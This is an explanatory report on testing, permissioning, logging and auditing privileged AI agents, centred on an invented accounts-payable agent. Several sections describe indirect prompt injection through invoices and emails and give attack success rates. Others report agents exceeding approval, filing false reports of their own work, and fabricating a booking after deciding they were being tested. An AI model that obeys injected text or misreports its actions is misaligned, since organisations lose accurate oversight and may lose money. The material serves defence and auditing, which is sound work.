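# How Organisations Evaluate and Audit Privileged AI Agents over Time

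## Privileged AI agents and why one test is not enough

A privileged AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on its own and has enough access that a mistake could seriously harm the organisation that runs it. It may pay suppliers, change customer records, alter code or run servers. Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance-technology leaders in the United States and Britain that put the share of organisations with agents that perform actions at 35%. This is a rough measure of how common privileged agents are, and Delinea has an interest in the answer because it sells access-control software.

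An organisation that gives an agent this kind of access has to judge whether the agent can be trusted with it. One test before launch is not enough, because the agent may change considerably in the months after it passes.

### Agents, tool calls and credentials

A chatbot answers a question and stops. A script, the usual form of business automation, follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In its example, an agent is processing receipts from a business trip when the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. A script would stop there. The agent may work out that it does not have the limit, and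 ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

The large language model at the centre of this loop can only produce output for other software to use, so it acts through tool calls. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives the inputs, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model, which continues from there. When an agent "makes a payment", an ordinary program carries out the model's request, and the organisation can check, refuse or record the request at that point.

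That program also needs a credential to get into the bank's system or the database. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is asking. It gives the agent access but doesn't settle what the agent may do with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this gap with an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise that renewing is a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, since renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would let it keep processing invoices, and try to pay. Even if the vendor and the amount are both within its limits, nobody gave it the task of committing the company to a contract.

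In a similar incident in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, ABC News reported. No attacker was involved, and the agent achieved what the user wanted. However, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

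Security specialists often use "privileged" in a narrower sense than the one above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone an organisation trusts with security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Privileged user accounts* also includes accounts with limited rights that can still bypass some of a system's controls. A payments agent might fit neither definition and still send a month's money to a thief, so possible harm is the better measure here. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary.

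### An invented accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical company has an accounts-payable agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with purchase orders and pays them. The agent makes 400 payments each working day. Three times a week, it also changes a supplier's bank details on file, usually because the supplier has written to say it has moved banks. Over twelve weeks (60 working days), the agent makes 24,000 payments and 36 changes to bank details.

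A wrong payment costs the company the amount of one invoice, but a wrong bank detail diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices, which could ruin the company's results for the quarter. So nearly all the evidence the company collects is about the less dangerous action.

By official advice the agent should probably not have this job. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and they recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing bank details is hardly that. Some firms have plainly gone further than the agencies would like: in Delinea's survey, 84% of the organisations that used AI in their critical business software had run into at least one problem with it over the previous twelve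 months, and the problems included incorrect financial transactions. (The figure covers simpler AI tools as well, so it gives no error rate for agents.)

### Why approval goes out of date

If the company tries the agent on a few hundred old invoices, likes the results and approves it, it has approved one particular combination of parts. Anthropic lists four parts that shape an agent's behaviour: the model, the tools, the environment in which it runs, and the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains its state and produces effects outside itself. On either definition, the company can keep the same model and still end up with a different agent from the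 one it approved.

The model often changes when the supplier replaces one version with the next, and Anthropic acknowledges that a single generation can meaningfully shift what agents can do. The instructions can also change, for example if someone in finance rewrites them to clear a backlog. Tools can change without any decision by the company using the agent. OpenAI warns that an update may give write access to a connector (the software link between an agent and another system) that was previously read-only.

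An AI agent's permissions tend to widen. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a trade article from a vendor, describes how this usually happens. A team borrows an existing account or key for a pilot, the pilot goes into production with its original token still active, and the agent gets broader rights as it takes on new tasks. Access can also last longer than it is needed. The trade publication SC Media gives the example of an agent built for a three-month data migration. It keeps its database access indefinitely because the company's procedure for removing access starts only when an employee leaves. Specialists use the term "standing access" for access that stays active whether or not a task is under way.

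The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents start to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The same mistake can occur inside the software on a much shorter timescale. If a system checks an agent's permission only at start-up and not at each tool call, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid.

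Data and incoming cases also change, even when nobody modifies the agent. The invented company might take on foreign suppliers, whose invoices use currencies and layouts that weren't in the test. Drift is a change over time in the agent's behaviour or in the cases it handles, and the company can look for it only after launch.

Standards bodies have not solved the problem of granting the right access in advance. Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an organisation can establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at launch what the agent will have to do. They also ask whether authorisation can adjust when an agent gains new tools.

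Even if nothing changed, a test would still be only a sample of the agent's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because the models involve some randomness. They add that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A good result on a few hundred invoices is useful, but it is mostly evidence of how the agent handled those invoices.

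### Prompt injection

An attacker can redirect an agent without changing its model, instructions or permissions. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process. In Anthropic's example, an email contains instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model reading the inbox might follow them. The method works because, as OpenAI explains, documents and tool results can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's own instructions.

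An injection is "indirect" when the hostile text sits in outside content, and the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record. For the accounts-payable agent, this would most obviously be an invoice with a line about new bank details. The company cannot keep outsiders' documents away from the agent, because reading them is its whole job.

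Estimates of how often the attack succeeds vary widely. The *Systematic Survey* cites benchmarks with success rates above 60%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (roughly 3%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gap between the two sources is probably due to how attempts were counted, since the competition's rates include every failed attempt by every amateur.

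Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, not as real-world frequencies. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to find out or guess. But a real attacker can send more than one invoice. If each hostile invoice has a 0.5% chance of success, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 8.5% each, it is almost certain. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, supports the general point that moderate success rates add up to substantial risk over many interactions. Both suppliers have since released newer models, so a company that chose its model by the competition's ranking would have to test again.

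In most of the competition's scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer, and thousands of attacks succeeded in this. An agent could thus change a supplier's bank details on a stranger's instructions and then report that it had processed the invoice as usual. A manager who read only the agent's reports would not know about the change. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for them and hires outside testers to attempt them, but still tells customers that these defences together give no guarantee.

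### Who takes part, and what each of them does

The business owner, who in the invented company is the head of accounts payable, knows what the agent is for and answers for its mistakes. The security team sets the limits on what the agent can reach, and technical staff build those limits into the systems. These groups depend on one another. SC Media observes that business staff often cannot tell whether a given level of access is appropriate, while security staff can assess the access but not whether the business needs it. It advises having data owners approve access to sensitive data and system owners approve administrative rights.

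Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work and do not run payments themselves. Outside auditors also have a stake, because the agent's payments appear in the accounts they give an opinion on. The independence of outside auditors is worth paying for. In Delinea's survey, 95% of respondents were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, yet 26% reported access problems that auditors had found in consecutive years.

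The model supplier's responsibilities depend on who operates the agent. According to OpenAI, if the company runs the agent on its own infrastructure, the company manages the credentials and access controls while the supplier runs the model. If the supplier operates the whole platform, it does more of the security work, but the company still decides which data the agent may reach and which actions need approval. The supplier knows things about the model that no customer can find out. It also has a product to sell, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that companies test their own agents by their own methods, without independent verification.

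People use "evaluation", "monitoring" and "audit" loosely, but the terms mean different things. Evaluation is an attempt to learn whether the agent works well and safely. The company might give it invoices with known right answers, some of them designed to trick it, and count the errors. Monitoring shows what the agent is doing now, so that somebody can step in when, say, it sends a large sum to an account it entered the same morning. In an audit, someone independent confirms what happened, for instance by tracing some of the 36 bank changes back to the suppliers who supposedly asked for them.

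A company that does one of these well may still miss problems without the others. In the procurement case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker acted under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs looked legitimate, which delayed detection. An auditor who phoned the suppliers would have had a better chance of discovering the attack than staff who watched only the logs.

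Many organisations could not carry out a full audit of their agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. If both figures describe the same group, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything they do. Human review may also be getting rarer. The vendor survey of 800 IT leaders in ITPro found that a quarter of organisations required it before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier.

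### From first test to wider authority

The business owner states the agent's purpose and works out with the security team how much damage it could do. They give it the least access that the task allows and test it on ordinary and hostile cases. The agent then starts on low-risk work, and a person approves consequential actions. An action log records each tool call, and staff watch for trouble. Auditors compare the log with independent records, such as the bank's. The owner widens the agent's authority by one step if the evidence remains good and reduces it by one step if the evidence worsens. The owner and security team test the agent again whenever it gets a new model, tool or permission.

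## Testing an agent and setting its permissions before launch

Before launch, an organisation has to decide whether an agent should have access, and how much. The business owner should write down what result would justify that access before anyone tests the agent, because a team that has just watched a good demonstration may set the standard at whatever level the agent reached.

### Listing the agent and its owner

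OpenAI, which sells agents, advises companies to keep an inventory of every agent, including pilots. Each entry records who is accountable for the agent, what it is for, which systems and data it can reach, and what it can do there. In the invented company, the entry would name the head of accounts payable and list the invoice mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier file and the bank connection. It would also list what the agent may do with each, since a "bank connection" could mean reading a balance or sending money.

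Inventories of agents are often incomplete. As PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* explains, a developer can create an agent inside a business application in under a minute, and later change or delete it, without involving the system that manages employees' accounts. Software vendors also bundle ready-made agents into their products, according to TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed*, so a company may have agents it never set out to acquire.

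Agents can also lose their owners. *Who Approved This Agent?* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes agents that keep their access while the teams around them change, often until no clear owner is left. An agent without an owner should not proceed past this step, because nobody could judge whether it still needs its access.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it log in as an employee. If the accounts-payable agent uses its manager's login, the bank's records will show her name on 24,000 payments in twelve weeks, and nobody will be able to tell the agent's payments from her own. The agent also gets all her other permissions, which probably include approving payments, so it could approve its own.

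The Hacker News considers personal assistants the easiest agents to govern, because an assistant that works for one employee within that employee's permissions has an obvious owner and loses its access when the employee does. But an agent that serves a whole department has no single user to inherit access from. Even for an agent closely tied to one person, OpenAI recommends giving the agent its own identity, so that the company can observe and limit it separately.

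Another option is a shared service account, a software account that several people or programs use. This was reasonable for programs with one fixed job, but an agent takes requests from many people, so its account needs enough access to serve all of them. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (2026) gives the example of a company of about 1,000 employees whose marketing team shares an agent with broad access to customer data. A new hire, whose permissions are deliberately narrow, asks the agent to analyse why customers are leaving. The agent replies with sensitive details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself.

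Nobody broke a rule or misconfigured anything. The database checked whether the agent was allowed to see those records, and it was. The log then attributed the access to the agent, so a reviewer would not learn who had asked. Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, wrote the article and does not name the company involved, so the case is better read as an illustration than as a documented incident. The same thing can happen wherever a shared agent has more access than some of its users and no system also checks the user's permissions.

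The third option is to give the agent its own identity and delegate short-lived permission to it for a particular task. In OpenAI's description, a request for work creates a task, usually represented by a token (a piece of data that proves permission). The token is tied to the running agent and to the person or system that made the request, and it can include the task's purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges the token for narrower credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. For an incoming invoice, one credential might allow the agent to read the matching purchase order and another to submit a single payment. A separate credential manager can keep the credentials out of the text that the model reads, which makes it harder for a malicious invoice to trick the model into revealing them.

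This method also removes most standing access. The accounts-payable agent changes bank details 36 times in twelve weeks. If each change takes ten minutes, the agent needs that permission for six hours in total. Standing access would leave it open for all 2,016 hours of the twelve weeks, and an attacker could exploit it during any of them.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent's "identity" can refer to several things: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, or the authority a person has delegated to it. A company can verify one of these and still be wrong about another. A certificate can prove that the right process is running, but it cannot guarantee what the process will do next. Under their rule for delegation, each handover may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. If the accounts-payable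 agent asked a second agent to convert currencies, the second agent should be able to read the amount but not pay anyone.

Existing standards only partly support that rule. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one application act in another on someone's behalf, handles a single handover of authority well but cannot pass authority through a series of handovers. A company can avoid this problem for now by not letting its agent delegate.

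Separate identities seem to be rare. Otsuka and colleagues repeat figures from another source showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. This may be partly because narrow permissions are difficult to write. PCQuest notes that an agent often receives its OAuth permissions at creation, and that these tend to be broader than any one task requires. Older applications may offer only a few broad roles. If the company's accounting system has a single role for editing suppliers' postal addresses and bank details, the company would have to put a small program between the agent and the system to pass on address corrections and refuse other changes.

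Before launch, the company should also check that it can take back the agent's access. OpenAI warns that stopping the agent and revoking its credentials are separate operations. A token that another service already holds may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

### Permission to read, propose, change and approve

Access to one system can cover actions with very different consequences. It helps to separate four of them: reading a record, proposing a change to it, making the change, and approving a change that someone else has proposed. A cautious set of permissions for the accounts-payable agent at launch might look like this:

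| | Read | Propose | Change | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and purchase orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payments to suppliers on file | Yes | Yes | Up to a fixed amount, with a matching purchase order | No |
| Supplier bank details | Only for the supplier on the invoice | Yes | Only after an employee approves | No |
| The agent's own permissions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agent never approves anything, because an approval is useful only if it comes from someone independent. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor substitute, since the same invoice might well fool both. Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* offers similar legal guidance, suggesting that a procurement agent might draft purchase orders below a set value but need a person's authorisation to approve or send them.

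The company handles payments and bank details differently partly because of the time review takes. An employee can easily review three bank changes a week and phone each supplier. Reviewing 400 payments a day at one minute each would take nearly seven hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading them properly within a week. For payments, the company therefore relies mostly on limits that the payment system enforces. It cannot rely on the agent's instructions to limit payments, because a prompt injection may override them.

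Companies should also limit what an agent can read because, as OpenAI points out, they cannot always undo a disclosure. OpenAI adds that permissions can be dangerous together even if each is acceptable alone. An agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company can leak that data. One that can change suppliers' bank details and make payments can send money to anybody, even if every payment must go to a supplier on file.

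An employee asked to approve a change also needs enough information to refuse it. An approver who sees only "update supplier record" is likely to approve it. OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the record it affects and the destination. For a change to a supplier's bank account, this means the old account, the new account and the supplier's name. It would also be sensible to include the message that prompted the request.

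### A pilot built around a decision

Once it has set permissions, the company can run a pilot, a limited trial on real or realistic work. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* argues that a pilot should answer one question: what evidence would be enough to let this agent do this work for this team? GitLab sells AI agents for software development, so it benefits when pilots end in a purchase, but much of its advice would make a pilot harder to pass.

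In GitLab's example of a pilot, a team tests whether an agent can diagnose certain failures in pipelines, the automated steps that build and test new code, and prepare a fix without exceeding its permissions. The fix must pass the pipeline's tests, and a developer must accept it. The agent must also reduce the total effort of resolving a failure by at least 25% compared with the current baseline. The team agrees on the question and these criteria before the pilot starts, along with the next step if the agent succeeds, such as a limited rollout to one team. GitLab warns that without an agreed next step, a pilot becomes an open-ended experiment.

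The trial should also give the agent the level of authority the team might realistically grant it after launch. If the agent only recommends payments during the trial, the team will learn little about how safely it would make them.

For the accounts-payable agent, the head of accounts payable might write: "Decide whether the agent can pay matched invoices up to the fixed amount and prepare bank changes for approval, while reducing staff time per invoice by a quarter. If it can, it starts with the suppliers of one department." To have a baseline for comparison, she would first have to measure how long her staff take per invoice and how often they make mistakes.

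The Japanese edition of the guide, GitLab's *意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*, recommends testing the agent on realistic tasks, both routine and complicated, and on cases with missing, contradictory or hostile information. It also recommends including cases that the agent must not finish alone, because they exceed its authority or need a person's approval. The invented company could use a duplicate invoice, an invoice with new bank details hidden in the text, and a request to renew a contract.

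Some requirements are "hard gates", which the agent must meet regardless of its other results. A 90% success rate is weak evidence if the other 10% includes unapproved changes, and no time savings make up for an unapproved change. Mondaq similarly recommends that a pilot contract distinguish problems the supplier may fix and retest from those that pause or end the pilot.

GitLab also acknowledges the limits of small samples. An agent that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the accounts-payable agent, collecting 20 genuine bank changes would take nearly seven weeks, and a 14% failure rate would mean about five wrong accounts among the 36 changes. The company can write extra test cases to enlarge the sample, but these are only as good as its guesses about what real requests look like. When an action has to be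 predictable, GitLab suggests having the agent write a script, people review it, and ordinary software run it.

Organisations benefit from recording what the agent attempted in hostile test cases separately from what actually happened. In an example from OpenAI, text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may comply, but the repository's own rules should block the change. In that case, the agent has failed the test but the controls have passed. A company that recorded only the harmless outcome would not know how much it was relying on those rules.

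### The Korean and Singaporean test of data leakage

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In June 2026 the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 scenarios, including welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and writing public help pages. In each scenario, the agent encountered sensitive information. In one, it had to send a meeting summary to another company, using notes in which colleagues discussed suing that company.

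The institutes tested three unnamed models, and each institute built its own version of the test. Every model attempted every scenario ten times in each version, for 720 runs in total. Another AI model played the user. The agents had working email, calendar, file and database tools, and the institutes left irrelevant files in place so that each agent had to choose what to open.

For each task, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some measured correctness, such as whether the agent invited the right people, and others measured safety, such as whether it kept the internal notes out of the email. The model that played the user also scored the criteria, using the full record of the agent's tool calls. People checked a sample of about 10% and agreed with the model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's version and 95.6% in Korea's.

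Depending on the model and the set of scenarios, the agents met between 74% and 94% of the individual correctness criteria and between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. Across both institutes, the total was 189 of the 703 runs that finished within the limits, or about 27%. A gap of roughly this size is expected when a task has many criteria, because an agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time meets all ten in only 35% of runs.

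Agents that completed the task correctly were not always safe. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to disclose. In Singapore's version, two models met every correctness criterion in all 20 of their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model was slightly less accurate but leaked nothing. A company that tested only whether customers got their delivery updates would have picked one of the two models that leaked information.

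The agents' reports were sometimes false. In a refund task, an agent recognised that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and reported that it had not. In a flight-booking task, an agent reported seeing a payment confirmation that never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. Baek and colleagues conclude that testers should judge a run by what the agent actually did.

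An agent can also look safe because it never reached the dangerous step. One agent was supposed to summarise a list of software problems without revealing sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The scoring model rated this safe, while a human reviewer said the agent's ability to remove sensitive details had not been tested. The institutes left such cases out of the safety scores and counted them separately. For one model, they made up 19.1% of the safety criteria in one set of scenarios. In its own tests, the invented company should count how often the agent read the hidden bank details, as well as how often nothing went wrong.

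The institutes deliberately placed secrets in the agents' path, so these results do not show how often agents would leak secrets in real companies. The simulated user was also sometimes unreliable. It invented a flight confirmation in one run and began to behave like an assistant in around 5% of Singapore's runs. The models are anonymous, so a buyer cannot look up the results for the one it plans to use.

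Even a named score might not carry over to another setting. On the same six scenarios, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. The two specialist institutes had agreed on the scenarios and the scoring and still got such different results, so a supplier's published score is a poor guide to how the agent will behave in a customer's own systems.

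### What a sandbox test cannot show

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment where an agent can do no real damage. It is the right place to start testing, but it differs from production in ways that affect the results. TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans*, citing a report by the consultancy Deloitte, notes that pilots can run with small teams, cleaner data and isolated systems. The article is trade-press commentary and does not measure how much performance drops after the pilot.

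Differences in permissions are the easiest to overlook. A sandbox test of a payment limit shows only that the limit works there. The real bank connection has its own settings, which someone has to check separately, for example by submitting a small payment that the bank should refuse. The tester's access can also hide problems. In the marketing example, the leak to the new hire would not show up if a senior analyst ran the test, because she is allowed to see all the customer data anyway. Testers therefore need to repeat requests from accounts with narrow permissions.

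Test data is often too tidy. For example, old invoices that staff have already corrected lack the duplicates, missing order numbers and bad scans that the agent will have to handle. Real users are also less predictable than testers. They ask for things outside the agent's job, leave out information it needs, and keep pushing when it refuses.

Finally, an agent may notice that it is being tested. This happened rarely in the institutes' scenarios, and only in the flight bookings, but it sometimes changed what the agent did. When a booking site failed to open, one agent reasoned that it was in a demonstration environment, made up the reservation details and added the flights to the calendar. It is unclear from the run what the agent would have done if it had believed the booking was real.

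## Recording what an agent did

Once the agent moves from tests to real work, the company relies on the action log to know what the agent does. The log should let someone who was not present, such as an internal auditor six months later, reconstruct and confirm the agent's actions.

### What a log entry contains

Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays an invoice for £1,840 from an invented supplier, Harlow Paper. The log entry might look like this:

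| Field | Question it answers | Entry for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What started the work? | Invoice 7731, received by email at 09:52 |
| Person or system represented | For whom did the agent act? | Accounts payable department |
| Agent and model version | Which agent was it, exactly? | Payments agent 3.2, its model version, instructions version 14 |
| Permission | What allowed the action? | Token 5518: one payment to this supplier, up to £1,840, valid for five minutes |
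| Tool call | What did the agent try to do? | Submit a payment |
| Arguments | With what details? | Harlow Paper, account ending 4471, £1,840, purchase order 2096 |
| Result | What happened? | Bank accepted the payment, reference B-90217 |
| Approval | Who agreed to it? | Nobody needed to: matching order, amount under the limit (payment rules, version 5) |
| Time | When did it happen? | Submitted 10:14:02, accepted 10:14:03 |

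In the earlier example, the marketing agent's log did not show which employee had asked for the customer data, so recording whom the agent represents would have helped. Recording version numbers lets an auditor connect a run of mistakes with, for example, a change to the instructions the week before.

A log can easily record an agent's action but leave out its arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard from September 2026 lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. They include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent submitted a payment but not the payee or the amount.

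The result needs its own field because a request may fail. Khan and K S (2026, *Soei*) studied one developer's work with a coding agent and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would have shown those 40 edits as done. The payments log should also include calls the payment system refused, since several refused payments to an unknown account may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

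A company can also store the model's written reasoning. This may help explain a mistake, but it is still the agent's own account of its work.

### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

The agent might report at the end of the workday that it paid 400 invoices and that every payment went through. The model generated this report like any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the tool calls.

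Coding agents' reports of their own work often contain false or unsupported claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with session records and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This is not a rate of outright falsehood, because an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. In one case from the same collection of sessions, an agent reported that its change would create missing database tables before other programs looked for them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had edited the code, but the new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone.

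Reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A summary has to omit most of the detail, so this is not a fault in itself. However, reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a manager could not have used coverage to spot the troubled sessions. The two studies used the same public collection of sessions, so they are not fully independent, and neither covers payments.

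The action log is better evidence than the report because the harness, not the model, writes it as the calls happen. But the harness is part of the system under examination. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. (A language model read the source code, and a second model from another supplier also found none.)

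A log can mislead by omission even when every entry in it is true. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the message and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps like this or similar ones caused by badly formed calls, yet their logs looked complete.

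The bank's record of a payment is stronger evidence than the action log, because it shows the movement of money directly and neither the agent nor its harness can edit it. But it does not show which invoice prompted the payment or which model was running, so the company still needs the action log to explain the payment.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Someone with access to the log could edit it, perhaps to hide a payment to a friend. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one.

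Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function. For three payments, with hashes shortened to four characters, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. £1,840 to Harlow Paper | 0000 | 7c2e |
| 2. £960 to Denby Tools | 7c2e | a91f |
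| 3. £2,300 to Orrin Freight | a91f | 03bd |

Suppose a dishonest administrator changes the payee in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the hash of that entry gets, say, 5d60 instead of a91f, and knows something is wrong. If the administrator also replaces a91f with 5d60, entry 3 no longer hashes to 03bd. To hide the edit, he has to recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards.

An administrator who controls the whole log can easily rewrite it. Khan and K S wrote a chain of 42,398 events in under half a second on a laptop. The rewritten chain would be internally consistent, so nothing in it would reveal the change. The company therefore has to give a copy of the latest hash to someone the administrator cannot influence, such as the outside auditor. If the auditor received the hash 03bd last night and the administrator then changes an earlier entry, the rewritten log will not produce 03bd, and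 the auditor can see that it was altered.

An outside copy of the log protects only the entries made before it. If the company sends a copy each night, the administrator can still rewrite up to a day's entries, or 400 payments. Sending one every hour of an eight-hour day reduces this to about 50. Somebody also has to compare the copies with the log to detect edits.

Checking a long chain is slow because, to confirm that one old entry belongs to the log, an auditor has to work through everything between that entry and the latest trusted hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the hashes in a tree instead. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, software hashes four records separately, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair results into a single top hash. To confirm record 3, an auditor needs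 only that record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. She can compute the top hash from these and compare it with her own copy.

Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to the number needed to confirm an entry. Confirming an entry takes about 15 extra hashes in a log of 24,000 entries and about 27 in a log of 80 million. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a simple chain might require 800 MB of data to confirm a randomly chosen event, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

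The tree also gives a short proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Auditors should compare their copies of the top hash with one another, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain or hash tree can't show that every action was logged, because an entry the software never wrote has no hash to check. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) claimed protection only for entries made before an attacker takes over the logging machine. Kelsey later warned, in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place.

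Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

A second record, which the harness could not write to, exposed all 28. It stored the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Checking the log and this record against each other revealed both omissions and invented content in the log. In a harder test, with the rules fixed before the runs, the same method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented content in 84 unaltered logs. The test covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so its results can't be used to estimate the error rate in a payments department.

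Recording actions as well as messages was also important. In another experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the model's messages and the log contained the same false result. In all 11 runs with a failed test, only the record of the test program itself showed the failure.

### Reconciliation with the bank

The bank already keeps a second record of the invented company's payments. Reconciliation means matching the two records by reference number, payee, account and amount. An auditor checks that each payment in the log appears in the bank's record, then that each payment in the bank's record appears in the log.

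Comparing totals is not enough. The log and the bank's records might both show 400 payments on Tuesday even though one logged payment never reached the bank and one payment at the bank is missing from the log. If those two payments were for the same amount, the sums would match too.

| Mismatch | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| In the log, but not at the bank | The bank rejected the payment or has not processed it yet, the log shows a request as a success, or someone added a false entry |
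| At the bank, but not in the log | The log lost an entry, the agent paid by a route the log does not cover, or somebody else used its credential |
| In both, with a different amount or account | Someone edited the log, or software between the agent and the bank changed the payment |
| Once in the log, twice at the bank | The software sent the payment again after a timeout |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause. In a similar example from Zhao, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The company can rule out a person more easily if no employee shares the agent's identity.

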